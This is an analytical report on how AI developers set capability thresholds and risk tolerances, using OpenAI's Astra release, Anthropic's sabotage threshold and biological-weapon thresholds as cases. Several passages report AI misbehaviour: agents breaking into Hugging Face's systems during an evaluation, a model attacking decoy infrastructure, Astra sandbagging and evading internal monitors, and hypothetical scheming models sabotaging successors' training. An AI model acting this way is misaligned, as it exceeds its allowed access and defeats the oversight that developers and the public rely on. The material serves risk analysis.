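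An outside testing company, Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI had to decide whether a browser, an operating system and Irregular's mixed results counted as "many", and whether "hardened" meant the same thing in each test.

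On 7 August, before it had all this evidence, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capability. This reversed the usual burden of proof, in which a company must show that a model has crossed a threshold before adding safeguards. When the company must instead show that the model has not crossed the threshold, weak tests lead it to add safeguards rather than carry on as before.

Suppose OpenAI initially put the chance that Astra was Critical at 30%, and that a Critical model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, while a less capable one would pass 40% of the time, perhaps by remembering old flaws. If Astra failed, the chance would drop to about 3%, and OpenAI could reasonably rule out the Critical level. If Astra passed, the chance would rise only to about 50%. OpenAI would then wait if it required proof that Astra was Critical before acting, but would act if its policy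 was to do so unless it could rule that level out. OpenAI similarly says that some of its tests can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about Astra's abilities as a reason for caution, but it accepted some uncertainty about its safeguards. When it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, it said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It did not claim to have ruled out their failure, which might be impossible because no finite set of tests can exclude every jailbreak. OpenAI published no figure for how much uncertainty about the safeguards would be too much.

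### What the restricted release assumed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but did not give the public access to its strongest cyber functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but could not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

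This arrangement works only if OpenAI can distinguish defensive work from attacks, even though both can start with finding a flaw. OpenAI recognises that a user could combine permitted steps from several sessions or accounts to cause harm, and that someone could take over a trusted user's account. The release therefore assumes that the company can vet users well, notice stolen accounts and detect patterns that are visible only across multiple conversations.

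It also assumes that attackers cannot easily jailbreak the public version. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, a person who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But the test requests were deliberately difficult, one harmful answer is far from a complete attack, and the real system has further safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring. A risk estimate needs the share of attackers that the safeguards would miss, and neither the 8.5% nor the 59% chance measures that.

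OpenAI's list of disasters suggests how low that share would have to be. The company considered a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems costing billions of dollars. In an invented example, ten groups a year try one of these, and each has a 5% chance of success with Astra's full help, so one succeeds about every two years. Safeguards that stop 90% of the groups reduce this to one every 20 years. If each success causes $200 billion in damage, the expected damage is still $10 billion a year. Anyone who calls those safeguards sufficient has to dispute one of these figures or accept that much risk.

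Astra could also cause harm without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation (Astra was not involved). OpenAI later used decoy targets to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

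A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It had also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The safety of the release therefore depends partly on Astra not being inclined to do these things unprompted, because the monitors might not catch them.

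### From faster research to harm

In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". According to GovAI, Anthropic had already used this wording to explain the higher of its two earlier research thresholds. The new policy dropped the lower threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

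Anthropic has since replaced the fixed period. Under the current version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model can also meet it through the doubled pace of progress mentioned earlier, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic measures that doubling against both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If progress is normally a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

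Anthropic points out that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Experiments need computing power as well as people. If progress grew with the square root of the work researchers did, for example, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it.

Neither version of the threshold describes a harm. Faster research could bring better medicines as easily as better weapons, so the threshold makes sense only with several further steps:

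1. AI speeds up research enough to overcome other limits, such as computing power.
2. Dangerous abilities arrive sooner as a result.
3. Safeguards, oversight and governments do not speed up by as much.
4. A government, a criminal, an employee or the AI itself takes advantage of the gap.
5. The result is a catastrophe that slower progress would have avoided.

Anthropic addresses the second step, warning that faster AI research could cause threats in areas such as weapons development and robotics to emerge very quickly. It also mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". OpenAI is more explicit about the third step, warning that its oversight practices might no longer be good enough to identify and reduce new risks.

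Optimists and pessimists are most likely to disagree about the third step. Suppose that researchers foresee a danger 18 months before models become capable of it, and need 12 months to build protections, so the protections are ready six months early. If AI progress doubles in speed, the danger arrives after nine months and the protections are three months late. But if AI also shortens the work on protections to eight months, they are ready in time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and thinks this will let safeguards keep pace with capability. Laws, international agreements and the training of inspectors may be harder to speed up.

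Understandably, nobody attaches a probability to the threshold for automated AI research. For a cyberattack, analysts can estimate the number of attackers and the damage a successful attack would do. Faster research changes many other risks at once, so it has no single attacker or typical amount of damage. To calculate its effect, a developer would need to know how much sooner each danger would arrive, how long people would remain unprotected and what would happen during that time. Estimates might differ so much that readers would learn little from the final figure.

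The evidence, and any probability based on it, could also become less trustworthy when it matters most. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the results.

Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds for automated AI research at very different speeds. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. In the earlier example, a fivefold acceleration would cut the time until the danger arrives from 18 months to under four. Protections that take eight months would then be more than four months late. OpenAI might have a reason for the higher figure, such as greater confidence in its oversight, but the threshold doesn't include one. OpenAI also has a High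 threshold, equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching it calls for tighter security, but not for the safeguards against misuse or misalignment that a High cyber model may need.

Tests can help assess the early steps in the chain. Astra scored 78% on a test of finding bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, below the company's indicative score for High. It also did well at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI notes that this does not show it could design and run training at the largest scale. Neither test measures whether safeguards would keep up.

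### Sabotage depends on access

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. These systems must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that would permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic is most concerned about systems used inside AI companies. These systems might tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their safety.

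The definition of the sabotage threshold includes access, so the same model could be above the threshold inside an AI company and below it on a customer's laptop. A developer can avoid crossing it by taking away the model's access to training code. A developer can also cross it without training a new model, by trusting an existing one with more work. The threshold for automated research is different, because restricting access would not change a model's ability to do research.

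The definition covers what the system could do "if directed toward this goal", regardless of how likely it is to try. That likelihood becomes relevant when the developer has to argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage. Anthropic suggests that this argument rely at first on the systems' limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to dismiss, the developer would add code review, restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

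Unusually, the harm in this threshold is itself a change in probability. That makes it possible to write the risk as a product:

> added risk of catastrophe = chance of an attempt × chance that nobody stops it × rise in the odds of catastrophe

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a widely used internal model attempts sabotage in a given year, a 10% chance that nobody notices in time, and that successful sabotage raises the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points. The added risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, that is 50,000 expected deaths from one year of use. Code review that caught 99% of attempts instead of 90% would reduce this to 5,000. All these inputs are guesses, and "substantially" could mean a rise of one percentage point or of 20.

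The chance of an attempt is the hardest to estimate. Developers can watch how a model behaves, and OpenAI found that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that such tests cannot provide strong evidence against a model that is scheming, because it could save its catastrophic actions for a few occasions outside testing. More tests of the same kind would not solve this. A developer worried about scheming has to base its case on what the model can access and what people would notice, which it can check without knowing what the model intends.

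## Can a developer's risk tolerance be inferred from its thresholds?

Biological weapons offer the best chance to compare how much risk developers accept, because most of the large developers have a threshold for them and describe it in similar terms. A stricter threshold usually doesn't show that a company tolerates less risk than another. However, an outsider with reasonable estimates of how often people would attempt attacks and how much harm they would cause can put loose limits on a developer's tolerance.

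### Six biological thresholds

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table compares six companies' thresholds for models that could help less skilled attackers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Magic (a start-up that builds coding models) are based on the policies in force at that time. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

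| Developer and threshold | Who gets help | Degree of help | Harm named | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keep or improve its present protections |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Security controls during development, and misuse safeguards before release |
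| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios, compared with no generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Mitigations, and an approved safety case before general release |
| Meta, critical | Small groups with low or moderate skill | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Known weapons of medium impact | Mitigate the risk or stop development |
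| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled people, such as those with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" | A known CBRN threat | Take the level into account when choosing mitigations and deciding on release |
| Magic | Non-expert malicious actors | "Expert-level guidance" | A viable pandemic agent | "Strong mitigations" |

The companies use different words for similar people. Anthropic describes someone with a science degree as having a "basic" background, OpenAI might call the same person a "novice", and Microsoft calls them "medium-skilled". Microsoft also has a Critical level, which a model reaches if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. A reader who matched the companies' levels by name would therefore be comparing different attackers.

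Meta's test seems the most permissive, since a model might not "uniquely" enable an attack that people could carry out with other tools. But Meta also has high and moderate thresholds based on uplift, and its high threshold may be the better match for OpenAI's. Magic names the most severe harm, so a model that helped amateurs make a chemical weapon would not reach its threshold but could reach Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

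Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. The company cannot determine from tests alone whether a model has reached the threshold, because it must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack. The threshold doesn't specify that number or how much harm counts as "severe".

OpenAI and Anthropic also have higher thresholds for new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which OpenAI says could cause millions of deaths. It also covers a model that, with the right equipment, could make a regulated or new biological threat without human help. OpenAI promises to halt development at this threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, as it does at its Critical cyber threshold. Anthropic plans only to extend protections similar to its current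 ones to more uses.

OpenAI's response looks less tolerant of risk, but the halt might be short. OpenAI wrote its standard for Astra's cyber capabilities in less than a month. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry also suggest a lower risk tolerance than its own plans do.

### How much harm is catastrophic?

An observer also needs a figure for harm. Companies and legislators have published several definitions of severe or catastrophic harm, which differ widely.

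| Source of the definition | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's legal compliance document | More than 50 killed in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| Anthropic's policy | No figure | No figure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
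| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027 and appears to use California's figures. California's total of 50 people includes serious injuries. OpenAI's compliance document mentions only deaths, though as one example of the risks it covers. California's definition also applies only when a model gives expert-level help with CBRN weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

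Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also keeps the legal definition separate from its own, which makes its risk tolerance hard to infer. The middle biological tier in OpenAI's compliance document describes the same capability as the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, in almost exactly the same words, but the harm that counts as severe is at least 40 times greater in one document than in the other (if "thousands" means 2,000 or more).

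Suppose that a model at this threshold would cause one extra successful attack per century. The expected toll is 0.5 deaths a year if each attack kills 50 people, and 20 a year if each kills 2,000. Neither is a good estimate of what OpenAI tolerates, because 50 and 2,000 are the minimums in the two definitions and an average attack could be far worse. The forecasts discussed earlier imply more than a million deaths per epidemic, which would make the expected toll over 10,000 a year.

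These definitions contain no probabilities either. California's definition refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harm, which one lawyer might read as one in a thousand and another as one in a million. A definition of catastrophe therefore sets a lower limit for only one term in the formula.

### Different thresholds, equal tolerance

To infer a developer's tolerance, an observer puts estimates for a model at the threshold into the earlier formula for expected harm. As an earlier section showed, one threshold is consistent with many tolerances. Equal tolerances can also lead to different thresholds. For example, two developers that both tolerate 100 expected deaths a year from a model with ordinary safeguards can set different thresholds if they expect different death tolls. Differences in users and safeguards can have the same effect.

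| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year using its model | 10 | 2 |
| Share of attackers that ordinary safeguards miss | 80% | 50% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Threshold (added chance of success with the model's full help) | 0.125 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected deaths a year at the threshold | 100 | 100 |

B's threshold is eight times as high because B has fewer users and better ordinary safeguards. If A doubled its tolerance to 200 deaths, its threshold would rise to 0.25 percentage points, still a quarter of B's. Anyone who ranked the companies by how strict their thresholds are would then wrongly conclude that A was more cautious.

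B might also set a high threshold because it has a lower estimate of the threat. This would raise the threshold just as having fewer users would, but the consequences could be very different. If B expects two attempts a year and there are really ten, a model at its threshold would cause 500 expected deaths a year, five times the 100 that B is willing to tolerate. An observer who multiplied the true figures would get 500 and could not tell from it that B meant to accept only 100.

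A different baseline can make the same threshold look stricter. Suppose B's threshold of 1 percentage point is relative to a world without AI, and last year's models already add 0.5 points. B could instead state its threshold as 0.5 points relative to last year's models without changing its policy.

Competitors can also affect the safeguards required above a threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. If every attacker would use the rival's model instead, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards might not cause any extra deaths. OpenAI's risk tolerance would then appear to have risen if we counted all the harm involving its model, but not if we counted only marginal risk.

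### What bounds remain

Suppose an observer knows that a threshold corresponds to a 0.1 percentage point increase in each attempt's chance of success, after ordinary safeguards. The observer thinks that people would make between one and 20 attempts a year and that a success would kill between 5,000 and 500,000 people. The added expected deaths then range from 5 a year (1 × 0.001 × 5,000) to 10,000 a year (20 × 0.001 × 500,000).

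Dividing the top of each range by the bottom and multiplying the results gives the ratio between the two limits. Here the attempts vary by a factor of 20 and the deaths by a factor of 100, so the implied tolerance varies by a factor of 2,000. The table shows how this factor changes with better or worse information.

| What the observer knows | Lowest implied tolerance (deaths a year) | Highest implied tolerance (deaths a year) |
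|---|---|---|
| The ranges above | 5 | 10,000 |
| Deaths per success narrowed to 20,000–200,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| The ranges above, but an added chance of success of anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percentage points | 5 | 500,000 |

The last row is closest to the real situation, because developers describe the degree of help with words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Even an observer who knows the attempts and the deaths to within the original ranges, which is an optimistic assumption, cannot tell a tolerance of 5 deaths from one of 500,000.

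These limits are pessimistic because they combine the lowest values with each other and the highest with each other. The range is narrower if the observer is 90% confident in each of the two original ranges, errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other, and each quantity is as likely to be double its middle value as half of it (a lognormal distribution). The 90% range for the implied tolerance is then about 14 to 3,500 deaths a year, with a middle value of about 220. The top of that range is still more than 200 times the bottom.

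Even wide bounds can rule out some claims about a developer's risk tolerance. If the lowest estimate is 5 deaths a year, a developer that claims to tolerate no more than one must think at least one of the observer's ranges is wrong, and the observer can ask which. But on these estimates, the observer cannot challenge a claim to tolerate 1,000.

The lower bound is also more reliable than the upper one, because a developer that releases models just below its threshold with only ordinary safeguards has accepted that much risk. Adding safeguards above the threshold doesn't necessarily mean the developer would find the risk intolerable without them. It may have left a margin for error, or the safeguards may have been cheap enough to be worth adding anyway.

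Comparisons can be more precise than absolute estimates, because some of the unknowns cancel out. If two developers have similar users and safeguards, and the same view of the threat, the one whose threshold is at 0.5 percentage points tolerates five times as much expected harm as the one at 0.1. The ratio is the same whether a successful attack kills 5,000 people or 500,000. The same comparison works for two versions of one developer's threshold, as long as the new version changes only the degree of help. It doesn't work for Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons, which also changed the severity.

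### When developers act before the threshold

A developer's decisions can also indicate its risk tolerance. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer, and treated it as having High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution.

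OpenAI's precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent followed a series of warnings. OpenAI had rated o1-preview, an early reasoning model, as a "medium" biological risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. METR recounts that OpenAI later judged deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Anthropic had made a similar decision two months before ChatGPT agent was released.

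OpenAI has since described this approach as part of how it decides whether to accept a risk. In its compliance document, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, "even in the absence of direct evidence". Someone who read only the thresholds would miss how early the company acts.

Two developers with the same published threshold can add safeguards at very different estimates of risk, depending on how they handle uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is a 1-percentage-point increase in the chance of success, and tests can estimate a model's effect only to within a factor of three. A developer that waits for proof that the model has reached the threshold adds safeguards when its best estimate reaches 3 points, since the true figure must then be at least 1. A developer that adds safeguards unless it can rule out the threshold does so at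 about 0.33 points, since the true figure could then be as high as 1. The first developer allows a best estimate nine times as high as the second.

More accurate tests would bring the two developers' thresholds closer together. If tests were accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the cautious developer would act at about 0.67 points instead of 0.33. It would look more tolerant of risk even though its risk tolerance hadn't changed.

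A precaution is also better evidence of a developer's risk tolerance when the developer has to give up more to take it. OpenAI was able to launch ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for a High model already in place, so the decision does not show whether it would have delayed a product to add them. OpenAI gave up more when it later paused some work on Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so those decisions are better evidence of what it will not accept. But OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public. Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI and its competitors faced growing scrutiny after their models bypassed safeguards during testing.

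A developer's conduct can also suggest a higher risk tolerance than its written policy does. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI appears to have dropped a limit that had become inconvenient, but it could also have decided that the tests were a poor guide to real attacks, and an outsider cannot tell which without knowing its reasons.

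### Scores for stating a risk tolerance

Inference would be unnecessary if developers stated their risk tolerances. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI looked for such statements in the policies of all 12 companies. They scored the policies on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

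The researchers scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A brief acknowledgement earned 10%, and a partial treatment with few details earned 25%. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each area first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none published probability or severity scores for the risks it identified. The table gives each company's overall score and its score for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes risk tolerance.

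| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing company practice on each criterion. It would get 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, so companies could learn much less from one another about analysing risk than about governance.

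The difficulty of estimating probabilities does not fully explain the low scores. A company could have earned some credit without publishing a number, because one criterion allowed it to define its tolerance in words, for example by describing a scenario it would not accept. The evaluation found that companies instead used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable conditions, even qualitative ones.

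The scores measure what companies have written down, not how much risk they accept, so a company scoring 5% might be more cautious than one scoring 28%. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that a company could have strong private practices, fail to keep its public promises, or set a clear threshold at a dangerously high level. Scoring also required judgement, and other evaluators have reached different results. AI Lab Watch gave Meta only 5% overall after considering more than its framework.

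SaferAI had some ties to what it was grading. It had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and it took its criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the evaluation. It graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. This casts little doubt on the finding about risk tolerance, since anyone can check the 12 documents for a stated limit.

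### What developers would have to disclose

For an outsider to work out a developer's tolerance to within a factor of ten or so, the developer would have to publish at least the following:

1. **The degree of help at the threshold.** This means the chance of success with and without the model, for a specified group of people and a specified baseline.
2. **The number of attempts.** The developer would have to estimate how many attackers would use its own model, as opposed to a competitor's.
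3. **The harm from a success.** A minimum such as 50 deaths is not enough, because the expected harm depends on the average.
4. **The strength of its safeguards.** It would need separate estimates for its ordinary safeguards and for the ones it adds above the threshold.
5. **Its rule for uncertainty.** Outsiders need to know how large a safety margin it uses and how unlikely a capability must be before it considers it ruled out.
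6. **The scope of the tolerance.** It might apply to one model or to all of the company's models, and might or might not depend on what competitors do.

The fourth item is often the vaguest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's sections on safeguards commit the company to very little because they do not specify a level of assurance. If OpenAI required safeguards to stop only 90% of attackers, it would accept ten times as much risk above its threshold as if it required 99%.

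OpenAI may already have some of this information. Its compliance document mentions unpublished risk estimates, and OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. If OpenAI published those records, even with sensitive technical details removed, outsiders would learn much more than they do from the thresholds.

The law doesn't require most of these disclosures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Developers may include risk estimates in the tiers, but the passage METR quotes doesn't require them to.

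Safety cases could eventually fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star", and the company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines concern training, and a safety case for releasing a model with biological capabilities would need different evidence, including estimates of who might misuse it.

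If a developer published all six items, readers could multiply the figures to work out its risk tolerance, so it could spare them the calculation by stating the tolerance too. If it considered the details too sensitive to publish, it could show them to an independent auditor, who could check the calculation and report only the resulting range.

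## How can a capability threshold be derived from a stated risk tolerance?

Outsiders struggle to work out a risk tolerance from a capability threshold, but a developer can do the calculation in the other direction. Koessler and colleagues describe four steps:

1. State a risk threshold.
2. Build risk models that trace how capabilities could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
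4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

The level found in step 3 becomes the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs the safeguards from step 4. Companies in other industries more often estimate the risk of an activity and compare it directly with the limit. But American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to help decide which safety requirements to impose on power plants, an approach close to the one Koessler and colleagues propose for AI.

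### From tolerated deaths to an allowed rise in success

Suppose a developer tolerates 50 additional expected deaths a year from biological attacks that use its model. It estimates that people will make five attempts a year and that a successful attack would kill 10,000. Without safeguards, the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than

> 50 ÷ (5 × 10,000) = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

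Now suppose the developer adds safeguards that stop 90% of attempts from benefiting from the model. Only one attempt in ten gets the model's help, so the allowed rise is ten times as large, or 1 percentage point. In general:

> allowed rise = tolerance ÷ (attempts × share that safeguards miss × deaths per success)

The developer now has two capability thresholds. A model that adds more than 0.1 points needs safeguards, and one that adds more than 1 point needs safeguards that stop more than 90% of attempts. The table shows how both thresholds change when one assumption changes.

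| Assumption changed | Allowed rise without safeguards (percentage points) | Allowed rise with safeguards (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 |
| A success kills 100,000, not 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| People make ten attempts a year, not five | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Safeguards stop 80% of attempts, not 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The developer tolerates 500 deaths, not 50 | 1 | 10 |

If the harm is ten times greater, either limit falls to a tenth of its value. A modest drop in safeguard strength also matters, because safeguards that stop 80% of attempts let through twice as many as safeguards that stop 90%.

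Before it chooses a number such as 50, the developer has to decide what the number covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. They later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three, about the same total. If the developer's limit of 50 deaths also covered cyberattacks and sabotage, and it divided the deaths equally, biological attacks would get about 17, and the allowed rise without safeguards would fall to 0.03 points. The developer also has to decide what period the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but point out that someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon, so the attack could fall outside a one-year limit.

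The figure of 50 is invented. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose real limits in three main ways: they look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copy other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. Copying is the most common, but it can produce a badly wrong limit. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Applied to all eight billion people in the world, that limit would allow 8,000 deaths a year, and would let the developer's model add 16 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without any safeguards. Regulators usually have a separate limit for events that kill many people at once, so the one-in-a-million figure is the wrong one to copy for an epidemic.

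The risk model in this example has only one scenario. Ideally, a developer would model every route from a capability to harm, but Koessler and colleagues accept that the developer may have to start with a few important ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends working out how each scenario relates to the wider category of risk and adjusting the limit to match. If the developer thinks its scenario accounts for half of the biological risk, it should allow that scenario 25 deaths instead of 50, which halves the allowed rise.

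Koessler and colleagues recommend that the calculated threshold inform a developer's choice of capability threshold but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The developer should also consult experts and follow principles of safe design, such as having several layers of protection, which help even if the estimates are wrong. If the calculated limit is 1 percentage point, for example, the developer might settle on 0.5 because its experts distrust the figure for attempts. As risk estimates improve, developers could rely on them more.

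They also suggest using risk thresholds to directly inform, but again not determine, decisions about a particular model. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators.

A developer that may set the calculation aside when it distrusts the estimates can also do so when it dislikes the result. Publishing the calculated limit next to the chosen one, and explaining the difference, would make the two reasons easier to tell apart.

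### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version of the procedure, in which developers turn their risk tolerance into pairs of measurable limits. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for risk, such as a test score. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work. When a model reaches a certain level on the risk indicator, its safeguards must reach a certain level on the control indicator.

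The developer cannot choose all of these freely. Once it has set a tolerance and a level of the key risk indicator, the risk model determines the minimum level of the key control indicator. In the running example, the tolerance is 50 deaths, so each level of capability requires a certain strength of safeguards:

| Rise in success with the model's full help (percentage points) | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
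|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 99% |

The developer can also use the table in reverse, starting from its safeguards. If its best safeguards stop 90% of attempts, it can tolerate a rise of at most 1 point. Campos and colleagues think developers will often need to work this way, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. If a developer cannot reach the required level of control, they want it to pause development until it can.

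The required level also depends on conditions outside the model. Campos and colleagues recommend watching for external signs of risk, such as criminals using AI more often. If attempts rose from five to ten a year, a model that adds 1 point would need safeguards that stop 95% of attempts instead of 90%.

Developers might find the higher levels hard to prove. To be 95% confident that safeguards miss fewer than 1% of attempts, a developer would have to stop every one of about 300 independent test attacks. The testers would also have to be as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

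For a model in use, Campos and colleagues suggest indicators such as a score on a jailbreak test or the number of jailbroken conversations a month. These are easier to measure than the share of attempts that the formula needs, but they can't replace it because attackers can keep trying, as in the Astra example. Safeguards that block 99% of harmful requests would stop only about 60% of attackers who made 50 independent tries and needed one answer, so the allowed rise would be 0.25 points. Someone who read the 99% as the share of attackers stopped would set the allowed rise at 10 points, which is 40 times too high.

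Campos and colleagues suggest using security levels to specify protection against the theft of a model's weights. In an example they call fictional, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems. Its developer must then maintain the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They acknowledge that numerical links of this kind are still difficult to establish. Their rule about halting development is therefore hard to apply for now, since a developer without such a link does not know which level of control to require.

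### Turning an allowed rise into a test score

Testers can observe a test score but cannot directly observe a rise of 1 percentage point in a terrorist's chance of success, so the developer needs to know which score corresponds to which rise.

Suppose a developer asks a panel of experts how much a model would help an attacker at different scores on a biology test. The panel estimates that a model scoring 20% would raise the attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, one scoring 40% by 0.5 points, and one scoring 60% by 1.5 points. The developer should then introduce its safeguards at a score of 20%. If it draws a straight line between the last two estimates, it needs stronger safeguards at 50%, where the increase reaches the 1-point limit.

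If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people instead of 10,000, the limit with safeguards falls from 1 point to 0.1, and the corresponding test score falls by 30 points, from 50% to 20%. If new models gain 30 points a year on the test, a developer that underestimated the harm tenfold would introduce stronger safeguards a year late.

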